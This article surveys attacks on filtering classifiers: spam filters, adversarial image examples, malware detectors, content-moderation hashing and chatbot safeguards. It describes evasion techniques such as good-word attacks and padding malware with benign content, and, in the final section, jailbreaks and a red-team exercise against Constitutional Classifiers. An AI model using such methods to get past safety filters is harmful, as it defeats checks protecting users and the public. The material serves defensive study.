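# Malware and harmful-content classifiers as targets of attack

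## Filters for bad inputs and the image attacks they are compared with

A filtering classifier is a machine-learning model that separates bad inputs from harmless ones, so that a larger system can block the bad ones or send them to a person for review. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, such as a few hundred thousand emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels mostly agree with the human ones.

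Email scanners are the oldest familiar example of a filter for bad inputs. A mail provider runs each arriving message through a classifier and moves probable spam out of the inbox. Similarly, a photo platform uses a model to estimate whether an uploaded picture shows nudity, and holds back pictures that score above a threshold. More recently, chatbot companies have put a classifier in front of the chatbot to stop requests for things like help with building a weapon.

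In each of these settings somebody gains when the classifier errs, which is rarely true of a model that names bird species. Yet much of the research on fooling classifiers has used ordinary image models like that one. Researchers have since applied its vocabulary and its threat model (the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may do) to filters, which they fit poorly in some places and reasonably well in others.

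### From a score to a verdict

A classifier works on numbers, called features, that a program computes from the real object. In the spam filters of the early 2000s there was roughly one feature per word, recording whether the word occurred in the message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe the most popular design of that time, the naive Bayes filter. For every word, the filter holds a weight: the logarithm of how often the word turns up in spam divided by how often it turns up in legitimate mail. The message's score is the sum of its weights, plus a constant for how common spam is overall:

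score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter flags a message if its score exceeds a fixed number, called the decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a message scores 2.6. Adding the word "meeting", which has a weight of −0.9, lowers the score to 1.7, so the message gets through. Most current filters are neural networks, which compute the score in a far more complicated way but still compare it with a threshold at the end.

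A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a bad input that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also flags more harmless ones, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. When they treated blocking a legitimate email as ten times worse than letting a spam email in, the filter missed 94 spam emails and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When they treated it as a thousand times worse, the filter missed 165 and blocked 1.

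*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) defines a flagged query as any input that the model labels bad, even if the label is wrong. Its example of a wrongly flagged input is a picture of a cute puppy.

Evasion means changing a bad input so that the classifier labels it harmless, which is a false negative. An adversarial example is any input deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, whether or not that model is a filter. How hard either is to produce depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can calculate which changes move the score, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the labels.

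### The small-change model

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of photographs, a network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". On handwritten digits, the calculated changes left a network unable to classify any of them correctly. Random noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hardly readable to a person, but a network still got half of them right.

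*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such tiny changes matter, using arithmetic that also applies to the spam filter above. A simple model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. This rise can be large when there are many inputs. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε at 0.007, the score rises by 70. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave nearly enough like it. Their attack computes, for each pixel, which direction increases the network's error, and moves every pixel by ε that way. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an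 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change a well-known network's label for a photograph.

Out of this work came a standard formulation. Given a classifier f, an input x and its true label y, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Researchers mostly use either the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. They score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed within ε.

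The formula is popular largely because it is convenient. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes the norm as independent of the task, easy to evaluate, and suited to algorithms that must pull a candidate back inside the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theory of deep learning, still used the definition in July 2026, but cautioned that the norm limit is a threat model, not a full theory of what looks similar to people.

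The formulation carries several assumptions about the attacker, some of them easy to overlook:

- Any pixel may change, independently of the others, because every grid of pixel values is still a picture.
- The change must be small, and it starts from a picture that the attacker receives and does not choose.
- Every query costs the same. With white-box access this hardly matters. In black-box research the usual yardstick has been the total number of queries, which ran to more than 100,000 for an early attack that used only the model's verdicts.
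- Any wrong label counts as a success. Szegedy and colleagues picked the wrong label in advance, but in the common version a cat may become a dog or a teapot.

### Spam filters came first

Researchers had been studying attacks on classifiers for about a decade when the image results became famous in 2014. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to work on spam in 2004 and complain that a growing number of papers date it to 2014.

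The 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues treats classification as a game in which both players can gain or lose. The spammer gains from every spam email that gets through but loses something with each change to it, since a message that has changed too much no longer sells the product. The spammer's best move is to make the changes that lose the least while still getting the score under the threshold. If even those changes would lose more than the email would earn, the spammer leaves it alone. In the simplest version of the experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, and the number of spam emails the plain filter missed rose from 94 of 481 to all 481.

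The researchers then built a filter that anticipates this. For each incoming message, it also counts the probability of the spam emails that a spammer would have disguised as that message. It missed 93 spam emails. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 and the anticipating one 164. These results depend on the strong assumption that both players know each other's costs and that the spammer wrongly believes the filter is still the plain one. When the researchers let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped working, fell out of use and so became useful again.

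Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and dropped it. Their attacker has black-box access, one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and a penalty for each possible change. The task is to find the message with the lowest total penalty among those the filter passes. For filters that add up weights, they proved that an attacker can get close to the lowest penalty with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When the features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, and all changes carry the same penalty, the attacker can get within a factor of two of the lowest.

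The spam work, like the image work, measures an attacker's changes as a distance, in this case a weighted sum of the differences between the message and an ideal sales pitch. For the spammer, this distance represents lost sales. It has no fixed limit ε, but disguising the message stops being worthwhile once the disguise costs more than it brings in.

In the good-word study, Lowd and Meek measured black-box attacks on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them specifically to separate the two classes. The study counted how many legitimate-sounding words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no feedback, working from public collections of text, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum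 entropy. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 and 9, but finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages for each filter. Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam, yet it was easier to evade for an attacker who could send test messages. The word counts are weak evidence about scanners in use now, because they come from the researchers' own filters running on mail from 2004. The link between accuracy and fragility is the more durable finding, and it is a problem for anyone who chooses a filter by its accuracy on ordinary mail.

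### Who needs an invisible change?

By 2018 the small-change model dominated, and papers that used it often justified themselves by appeal to security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers it describes. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input:

- Some must make a change that no person could detect, starting from an input that they did not choose.
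- Some must keep the content but may alter it visibly. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers, who are on the pirate's side, put up with it.
- Some may submit anything that looks ordinary to a bystander, such as a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant.
- Some may submit anything that carries a payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run.
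- Some may submit anything whatsoever, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

They looked for a real product or service whose attackers belong in the first group and found no compelling case. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, though subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery. Attacks on filters fall mainly in the second and fourth groups. In the fourth, the attacker may not start from an original. Spammers, for example, have composed images from scratch to carry their text past a scanner. The chatbot case, which the 2018 paper predates, seems to belong in the fourth group too, since a person can word a harmful request in any way that still gets a useful answer.

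Gilmer and colleagues supported this with a small experiment. They tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. When they dropped that limit and changed background pixels freely, the defence misclassified every altered image. A cruder attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the image, needed a median of six queries to cause an error. Handwritten digits are a toy problem, but the test was fair to the defence in the way that matters, because a person could still read the digits.

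The small-change model has defenders, including Ian Goodfellow, who helped create it and co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. He noted there that research on small changes can be worthwhile basic science, with security uses that come later. Researchers originally hoped that solutions to an easily scored toy problem would carry over to harder ones, but the paper reported that this had not happened. Seven years later, *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, still described progress on the toy problem as slow.

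Evidence from working systems supports this. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They concluded that much less sophisticated attacks were more probable than small pixel changes and just as hard to stop. This is one team's experience at one company.

The small-change model is still useful for image filters. A tiny alteration to a photograph nearly always leaves its content intact, so an attacker on a photo platform can use one, and Debenedetti and colleagues got images past a commercial nudity detector this way. For images, the share of attacks that succeed within ε is therefore a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who isn't limited to small changes. The same doesn't hold for programs, because changing a single byte can stop one from running.

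The model also errs in the attacker's favour. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that researchers routinely grant attackers unlimited queries, which a real system would notice, and then reject any defence that is less than nearly perfect. So the standard model is too strict about the size of the change and too generous about access, and an attack result from image research can mislead in either direction when somebody applies it to a filter. Its four assumptions fail as follows:

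- An attacker cannot change a program or a message at will, because the result must still do its job.
- The change need not be small, since nobody holds the altered item up against an original.
- Queries differ in cost, because a flagged upload may lose the attacker an account while a harmless one costs next to nothing.
- Only one kind of wrong label helps, and an image that moves from one banned category to another is still blocked.

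## How malware detectors reach a verdict

Malware is software written to harm the people who run it, for example by stealing their passwords or encrypting their files for ransom. An antivirus product runs a series of checks on a file, starting with the quickest, and stops once a check gives a clear answer, whereas the spam filters described above compute one score per message.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one malicious file through the whole series of checks. On the morning of October 24 that year, a user in St Petersburg downloaded a program named FlashUtil.exe from a malicious website. It posed as an update to the Flash media player but was brand-new ransomware, now known as Bad Rabbit. Microsoft describes much the same arrangement in its later documentation for Defender, the antivirus program involved, with quick checks on the user's computer followed by slower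 ones in the cloud.

### Matching known files

The scanner's quickest check is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and look it up in a blocklist of known malware and an allowlist of known harmless programs. A match is almost never wrong, but an attacker can change the hash by changing a single byte. Many vendors therefore also use fuzzy hashes, which *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) describes. These fingerprint chunks of a file separately, so a file that shares most of its chunks with known malware still matches.

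Other lookups check where a file came from. Defender checks the reputation of web addresses and domains as well as files. Apple scans programs that developers want to distribute outside its store and issues a ticket for each one that passes. According to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*, the company can later revoke the ticket, and Macs then refuse to open the program.

Analysts also write rules by hand, often for a pattern-matching tool called YARA. A rule lists patterns, such as a run of bytes or a piece of text, and a condition for combining them. For example, a rule might flag any file that contains at least three of five phrases from a known ransom note. Unlike exact hashes, rules can catch variants that nobody has seen yet.

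Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows*, ran about 2,700 public YARA rules on two collections of Windows programs. The rules caught 24% of the malware in the first collection and 34% in the second, slightly later collection. They also flagged about 0.9% of the harmless programs. A rule has no threshold to adjust, so any product built on these rules will have at least that false-alarm rate unless someone rewrites or deletes some of them.

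FlashUtil.exe was too new for a blocklist to catch. The scanner on the user's computer rated the file suspicious and sent a query to Microsoft's cloud service.

### Reading a file without running it

The next checks are static, which means that they examine the file but don't run it. A scanner has to know the file's type before it can pick the right model, and Gmail uses a separate small model just for that step. On Windows the usual type for programs is the Portable Executable, or PE. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, describe its layout and the features that detectors take from it. The main ones are:

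- **Headers.** These tell Windows how to load the program. They hold its creation time, the number and sizes of its sections (the blocks that contain its code and data) and the place where execution starts.
- **Imported functions.** A program borrows most of its abilities from Windows and lists the functions it needs. A calculator that imports functions for writing into another program's memory deserves a closer look.
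- **Strings.** Readable text inside the file can include web addresses, file names or the wording of a ransom demand.
- **Byte statistics.** These record how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look. Encrypted or compressed code looks close to random, and malware authors often compress their code to hide it.

Ling and colleagues call the set of all possible PE files the problem space and the set of all possible number vectors the feature space. A function φ computes the vector for a file z, a model f computes a score from that vector, and the detector flags the file if f(φ(z)) exceeds the decision threshold. Going backwards is hard because there is no general way to turn a chosen vector into a working program.

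In the newest version of EMBER, the most widely used public set of such features, φ produces 2,568 numbers. They include counts for 76 text patterns, details of the program's digital signature, and 88 numbers for warnings and errors from parsing the file. The warnings are useful because malware authors often alter a file after building it and leave the format slightly broken.

Some features separate malware from harmless files for reasons unrelated to behaviour. In a pilot, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, found that the year in a file's creation timestamp was enough to tell the two apart fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The timestamp worked because the two collections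 came from different years. The researchers removed it because it would have inflated the test score of any model trained on it.

### Trees on features, networks on bytes

One of the two main ways to build a static model is to train decision trees on expert-designed features. A tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a file imports more than 50 functions, and every path through it ends in a number. A single tree is a poor detector. In gradient boosting, developers train hundreds of trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier ones leave, and add up the numbers to get a score. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) compared four tree-based methods on EMBER features and found the boosted ones the most reliable.

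Other detectors use a neural network that reads the raw bytes, so nobody has to design features. MalConv, a well-known example, takes in up to two million bytes. It converts each byte into eight learned numbers and slides a set of learned pattern detectors along the sequence. It keeps only each pattern detector's strongest response anywhere in the file, and a final layer turns those responses into a score.

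In *EXE-Bench* (July 2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues compared 30 static models, which they had trained on the same set of about 600,000 programs. The table shows four of them. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged files that are malware) with the share of malware caught, and 1 is perfect. The robustness score, also from 0 to 1, summarizes how much malware a model still catches as an attacker rewrites or adds more content. The times are calculated from the benchmark's speed score, measured without a graphics card.

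| Model | Input | F1 on test files | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 | about 0.14 |
| BBDnn (network) | about 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 | about 0.02 |
| MalConv (network) | up to 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 | about 0.02 |
| ResNet18 (network) | the file drawn as a grey image | 0.97 | 0.01 | about 0.05 |

The models have similar F1 scores but differ widely in robustness. The trees were the most robust and also held up best on newer files. Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge still helps, at least with training sets of this size. BBDnn complicates that conclusion because it reads raw bytes and is nearly as robust as the trees. This may be because it reads so little of each file that it misses much of the added content.

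In November 2026, Basciano and colleagues tested a newer kind of language model, which reads a text and returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing anything. The input was a plain-text summary of each program, which for some models included its code translated back into something like the original source. When 13 models were asked a single question about whether the file was malware, their AUROC ranged from 0.40, worse than guessing, to 0.86. Asking 32 narrower questions about behaviour and combining the answers with boosted trees improved every model. The best system reached 0.9946, against 0.9901 for a conventional model given the facts in the summary. The gain over older methods was small, but analysts also get the 32 answers as an explanation of the verdict.

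### EMBER2024 and the files that everyone missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent public test of static detection. It contains 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. The files cover six formats: 32-bit Windows, 64-bit Windows, .NET, Android, Linux and PDF. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 the test set, so a model has to classify files newer than any it learned from.

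The labels come from antivirus products. The researchers called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the rest. This gives reliable labels but removes the most doubtful files, which probably makes the test somewhat easier than real life.

Joyce and colleagues' baseline, a boosted-tree model, caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a 1% false positive rate. Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on a real computer, so a 1% rate would produce many false alarms. The researchers note that many uses need a rate below 0.1%.

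They also set aside a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that enough products detected in later scans for the files to be labeled malicious. They published no detection rate for this set to compare with the 94.48%. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a model's precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model. It was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 when they mixed the challenge files with the harmless test files.

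Part of that drop comes from the mixture of files. The ordinary test set is half malware, whereas the challenge files make up only 2% of their test set, and precision falls when malicious files are rare even if the model is no worse. But the challenge files are also harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from families (groups of related malware) that were absent from the training set. Malware was even rarer in that mixture, yet the model still scored 0.8992. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mixture, also fell on the challenge files, from 0.9969 to 0.9542, so the model ranked a harmless file above a malicious one about 15 times as often.

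This is unsurprising, because the products that missed these files also use static models. A file that 70 scanners all miss probably has little in its headers or strings to mark it as malicious.

### Running the file

Static checks came close to blocking FlashUtil.exe. Models in the cloud that saw only a description of the file rated it suspicious, but not strongly enough to block it. Defender then locked the file on the user's computer and uploaded a copy, a step that Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* still describes. Within seconds, a neural network put the probability of malware at 81.6%. The default threshold for blocking was 90%, to protect legitimate programs, so Defender let the file run, and the malware infected the computer.

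Meanwhile, Microsoft ran the copy in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. A model that combined this record with the static features gave the file a score of 90.7%, just enough to block it. Defender blocked the next download, 14 minutes after the first. By then there were nine victims. Customers who had chosen a lower threshold would have been protected from the start, but would have had more false alarms.

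A behavioural detector looks mainly at a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or contact another computer. Each call in an attack can be ordinary. Ransomware opens a document, reads it, writes an encrypted version and deletes the original, and a text editor also opens, reads, writes and deletes files. Ransomware is recognisable by the order and repetition of its calls. Older detectors count how often each call, or each short run of calls, occurs. In runs of three, "open, read, write, delete" contains "open, read, write" and "read, write, delete". Newer detectors feed the whole record of calls to a neural network that processes sequences.

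Running a file in a sandbox has its own weaknesses. Each run must end after a limited time and shows only one of the paths the program could take. Some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing if it is. Defender therefore also watches programs on the user's real computer and sends suspicious sequences of behaviour to models in the cloud. This covers malware that appears harmless in a sandbox, but the program is already running by the time a model receives the evidence.

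The checks are ordered mainly by speed, since somebody is usually waiting to open the file. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check* (2026), an entry in a security checklist, gives 10 seconds as the default time Defender holds a suspicious file while it waits for a verdict from the cloud, though administrators can extend this. The few files that no automatic check can settle go to people who take the program apart by hand, which is the slowest step.

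Microsoft has built an AI agent that judges whether files are malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire* reports that, on public sets of Windows drivers, 98% of the files the agent flagged were malicious, and it found 83% of the malicious files. TechRepublic's *Project Ire* reports a harder trial on nearly 4,000 files that automated tools had failed to classify. In that trial, 89% of the files the agent flagged were malicious, but it found only 26% of the malware.

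### Three layers measured together

Companies rarely let outsiders measure a whole detector, so researchers mostly study single models. An exception appeared in September 2026. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector called OBELISK with three layers that resemble commercial ones:

- 236 YARA rules, plus an allowlist of Windows system files. The researchers kept only rules that raised no false alarm on the training data.
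- Boosted trees on EMBER features.
- A neural network named Nebula, which reads a record of the program's behaviour. The record comes from an emulator, software that imitates a Windows computer.

A signature check takes hundredths of a second, extracting the static features takes about 0.26 seconds, and emulation takes about 8.1 seconds. In the standard design, the static model has one threshold, and every file that scores below it goes on to the emulator, including nearly all harmless files. The average was at least 4 seconds per file, about as expected when roughly half of the files need an 8-second step.

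Ponte and colleagues then gave the static model two thresholds, set by a number δ. If the model's estimated probability of malware is δ or less, the file passes. If it is 1 − δ or more, the detector blocks the file. Only files in between go to the emulator. They tried values of δ up to about 0.037. The static model classified about 80% of the test files by itself, and most versions became roughly ten times faster than the standard one.

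The version that was quickest to train lost little accuracy, catching about 96% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The researchers trained its behavioural model on 3,373 records instead of the standard 67,611, which saved most of the 100 or more hours that the other versions needed. Detection improved as fewer files reached the emulator, because Nebula is less accurate than the static model. According to the Android study mentioned above, running a program produces fewer false positives than static analysis. But the behavioural layer was the weakest in OBELISK, and Ponte and colleagues think this reflects the current state of behavioural models more than their choice of Nebula.

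To test the designs under attack, the researchers added content, mostly from harmless programs, to 700 malicious programs without changing what they do. The standard design was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker. Its rules stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. The researchers' earlier study of YARA rules helps explain the higher figure. Adding content does not remove the patterns that a rule looks for, and it sometimes introduces new ones. In one case, pieces of a harmless telemetry program triggered a rule that the whole program did not.

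In the quickest version, once an attacker pushed a file's static score below 0.037, the detector let the file pass without running it. The behavioural model stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it, because it had learned from so few examples. A compromise with δ at about 0.003 lost less than 10% of detection under attack, on average, compared with the standard design. Attacks also slowed the detector down, because larger files take longer to process and more files reached the emulator.

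These robustness figures are probably too high. The researchers did not attack the behavioural layer, because they knew of no stable, well-maintained public tools for doing so. They also did not tune an attack against the complete system, since each attempt would have meant waiting for the emulator. The malware came from one collection, gathered in 2022. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any single figure, because the researchers prepared the attacks on every version in the same way.

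### How much still rests on rules

Vendors keep the internals of their products secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share of verdicts comes from static rules and known hashes. The vendors' published material suggests that both are still standard. In the OBELISK study, Ponte and colleagues cite documentation from Apple, Bitdefender, Microsoft and CrowdStrike that describes signature matching, which they say is often the main line of defence. Nearly every antivirus product uses static analysis in the broader sense, which includes models as well as rules.

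Apple is more open than most vendors about relying on rules. XProtect, the antivirus program built into macOS, finds known malware with YARA signatures, and Macs check for new signatures daily by default. It also has an engine that looks for unknown malware by its behaviour, and Apple uses the engine's findings to improve the signatures. Defender runs many machine-learning models, on the computer and in the cloud, alongside rules written by experts. It can also turn a model's verdict into a lookup. After the sandbox result on Bad Rabbit, the cloud service could block the file for everyone else by its hash alone.

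Experiments with public rules give a rough idea of how well rules work on their own. OBELISK's 236 rules correctly classified about 13% of the test files with almost no false alarms, and the larger set of 2,700 rules caught between a quarter and a third of the malware. Commercial rule sets are presumably bigger and better maintained, so these figures are more likely to understate what rules can do than to overstate it.

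## How platforms and AI services filter harmful content

Platforms that host users' posts and companies that run chatbots check content in much the same order as an antivirus product. They look up known material, run a model on anything new, and send some of the doubtful items to human reviewers. The right verdict is harder to define than for malware. Encrypting a stranger's files for ransom is malicious under anyone's rules, but one forum may remove a joke that another allows, and either may later change its rules.

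### Matching known material

People who trade images of child sexual abuse often pass around the same images for years. A platform can therefore compare every upload with a database of hashes of known images, without keeping the images themselves. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, checks pictures that users upload to its products this way, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

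The exact hashes in antivirus blocklists work badly for pictures because websites and messaging apps shrink and compress images, which changes the files even when no one is trying to evade detection. Perceptual hashes avoid this problem by representing how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes.

In a simple version, the program shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for the others. On a grid of four by four, a known image might give

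1101 0010 1110 0100

and a compressed copy of it

1101 0110 1110 0101.

The two hashes differ in 2 of their 16 positions, a count called the Hamming distance. If the platform sets its distance threshold at 3, it treats the copy as a match. An unrelated picture's hash would differ in about 8 positions.

The choice of threshold matters more as the database grows. If 64-bit hashes from an eight-by-eight grid count as a match when they differ by at most 10 bits, a random hash would match a given database entry about once in 100 million comparisons. Against a million entries, roughly 1% of unrelated uploads would match something. Lowering the threshold to 5 bits cuts that to about one upload in two million but misses more of the heavily edited copies. Chance matches would be more common than these figures suggest because real pictures share patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

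Even a perfect hash-matching system detects only content that is already in its database, so it misses new photographs and newly written messages.

### Scoring new material and asking people

To detect new harmful material, a platform needs a classifier, such as the nudity detectors and spam filters described earlier. OpenAI runs one for child sexual abuse images. A company must then decide how to respond to a high score, and blocking is only one option. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm. If one flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the reply.

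A score can also simply mark a conversation for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes such a system, which has been running since June 2026. After replying, Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation, which the user doesn't see. On the model Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss.

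Platforms want to send human reviewers only the items that the model is likely to get wrong. The obvious way is to send the items on which the model is least confident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how well this works, using about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public test sets. Six general-purpose open models labeled each item "flag" or "do not flag". A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen label.

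All six models were overconfident. Hu reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 by dividing each model's raw scores by a single fitted number. This helps a platform interpret a score of 0.9, but it does not change the labels or the order of the items, so the same items still go to reviewers.

Ranking items by the model's confidence separated correct from incorrect decisions well for some models and poorly for others. If reviewers take the less confident half of the items, the error rate on the other half is 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, down from 13.6% on all items, and 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3%. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% wrong, because its confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right. A large platform could send far fewer than half of its items to people, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

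### Classifiers that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a platform's rules from thousands of past decisions. When the rules change, people have to relabel the examples and engineers have to retrain the model, which can take months. A policy-reading classifier takes both the item and a written policy as input and labels the item by that policy, so the platform can change the rules by editing the policy.

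*AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes CoPE, an open model of this kind with nine billion parameters, which labels an item in under a fifth of a second on one consumer graphics card. General chatbots tend to fall back on the safety rules they learned in training whatever the policy says, so CoPE's developers trained it to follow the policy it is given. As a demonstration, Willner made a filter for requests to undress real people in photographs. The filter took about an hour to make and worked well on real requests collected from the social network X.

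Willner co-founded the company that sells this system and had not tried the filter on a second set of requests. Willner also concedes that the method needs rules that people can apply with reasonable agreement, unlike "This feels creepy."

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *SafePyramid*. They used language models to help write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, and gave each conversation three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety rules. The model has to identify exactly which rules the conversation breaks, usually five to seven. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model succeeded.

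| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 is a general model, while gpt-oss-safeguard is a smaller open model that OpenAI built for reading policies. gpt-oss-safeguard does nearly as well as GPT-5.5 if someone has already identified which parts of the policy are relevant to each rule, but it almost always fails when it has to combine the rules itself. Asking about one rule at a time requires more queries, with 30 needed for a policy of 30 rules.

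Policy-reading filters would perform better in use than these scores suggest. A platform usually needs to know whether a post breaks any serious rule, and it can accept a model that finds five violations out of six. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models matched a keyword in the conversation to a rule without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea, and this kind of error would matter anywhere.

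### Training a filter from a list of rules

A written policy can also be used to generate training data. Anthropic did this in January 2025 for the narrow purpose of stopping Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers already train chatbots to refuse such requests, but users get around the training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. The greatest worry is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed help with many steps in a row and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

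Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put separate classifiers before and after the chatbot. They built them in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The allowed side is there to keep the filter from refusing everything that sounds like chemistry.
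2. They had a language model without safety training write questions covering both sides of the list, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. They multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks. The researchers added a large stock of ordinary harmless questions, written by contractors.
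4. They fine-tuned two language models on the result, one to judge prompts and the other to judge replies.

The output classifier checks a reply as it appears on the user's screen. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and if the estimate crosses the decision threshold, the reply stops. Because a single high score ends the reply permanently, the researchers trained the classifier by gradually replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far. The input classifier also learns to block prompts that ask for a reply in a private code, because the output classifier might not be able to read it.

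About 183 red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses, first tested a prototype filter. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of real Claude traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

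Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version of the system with a longer list of allowed content, recalibrated thresholds and smaller classifiers. Of thousands of machine-written jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant according to the paper. The extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

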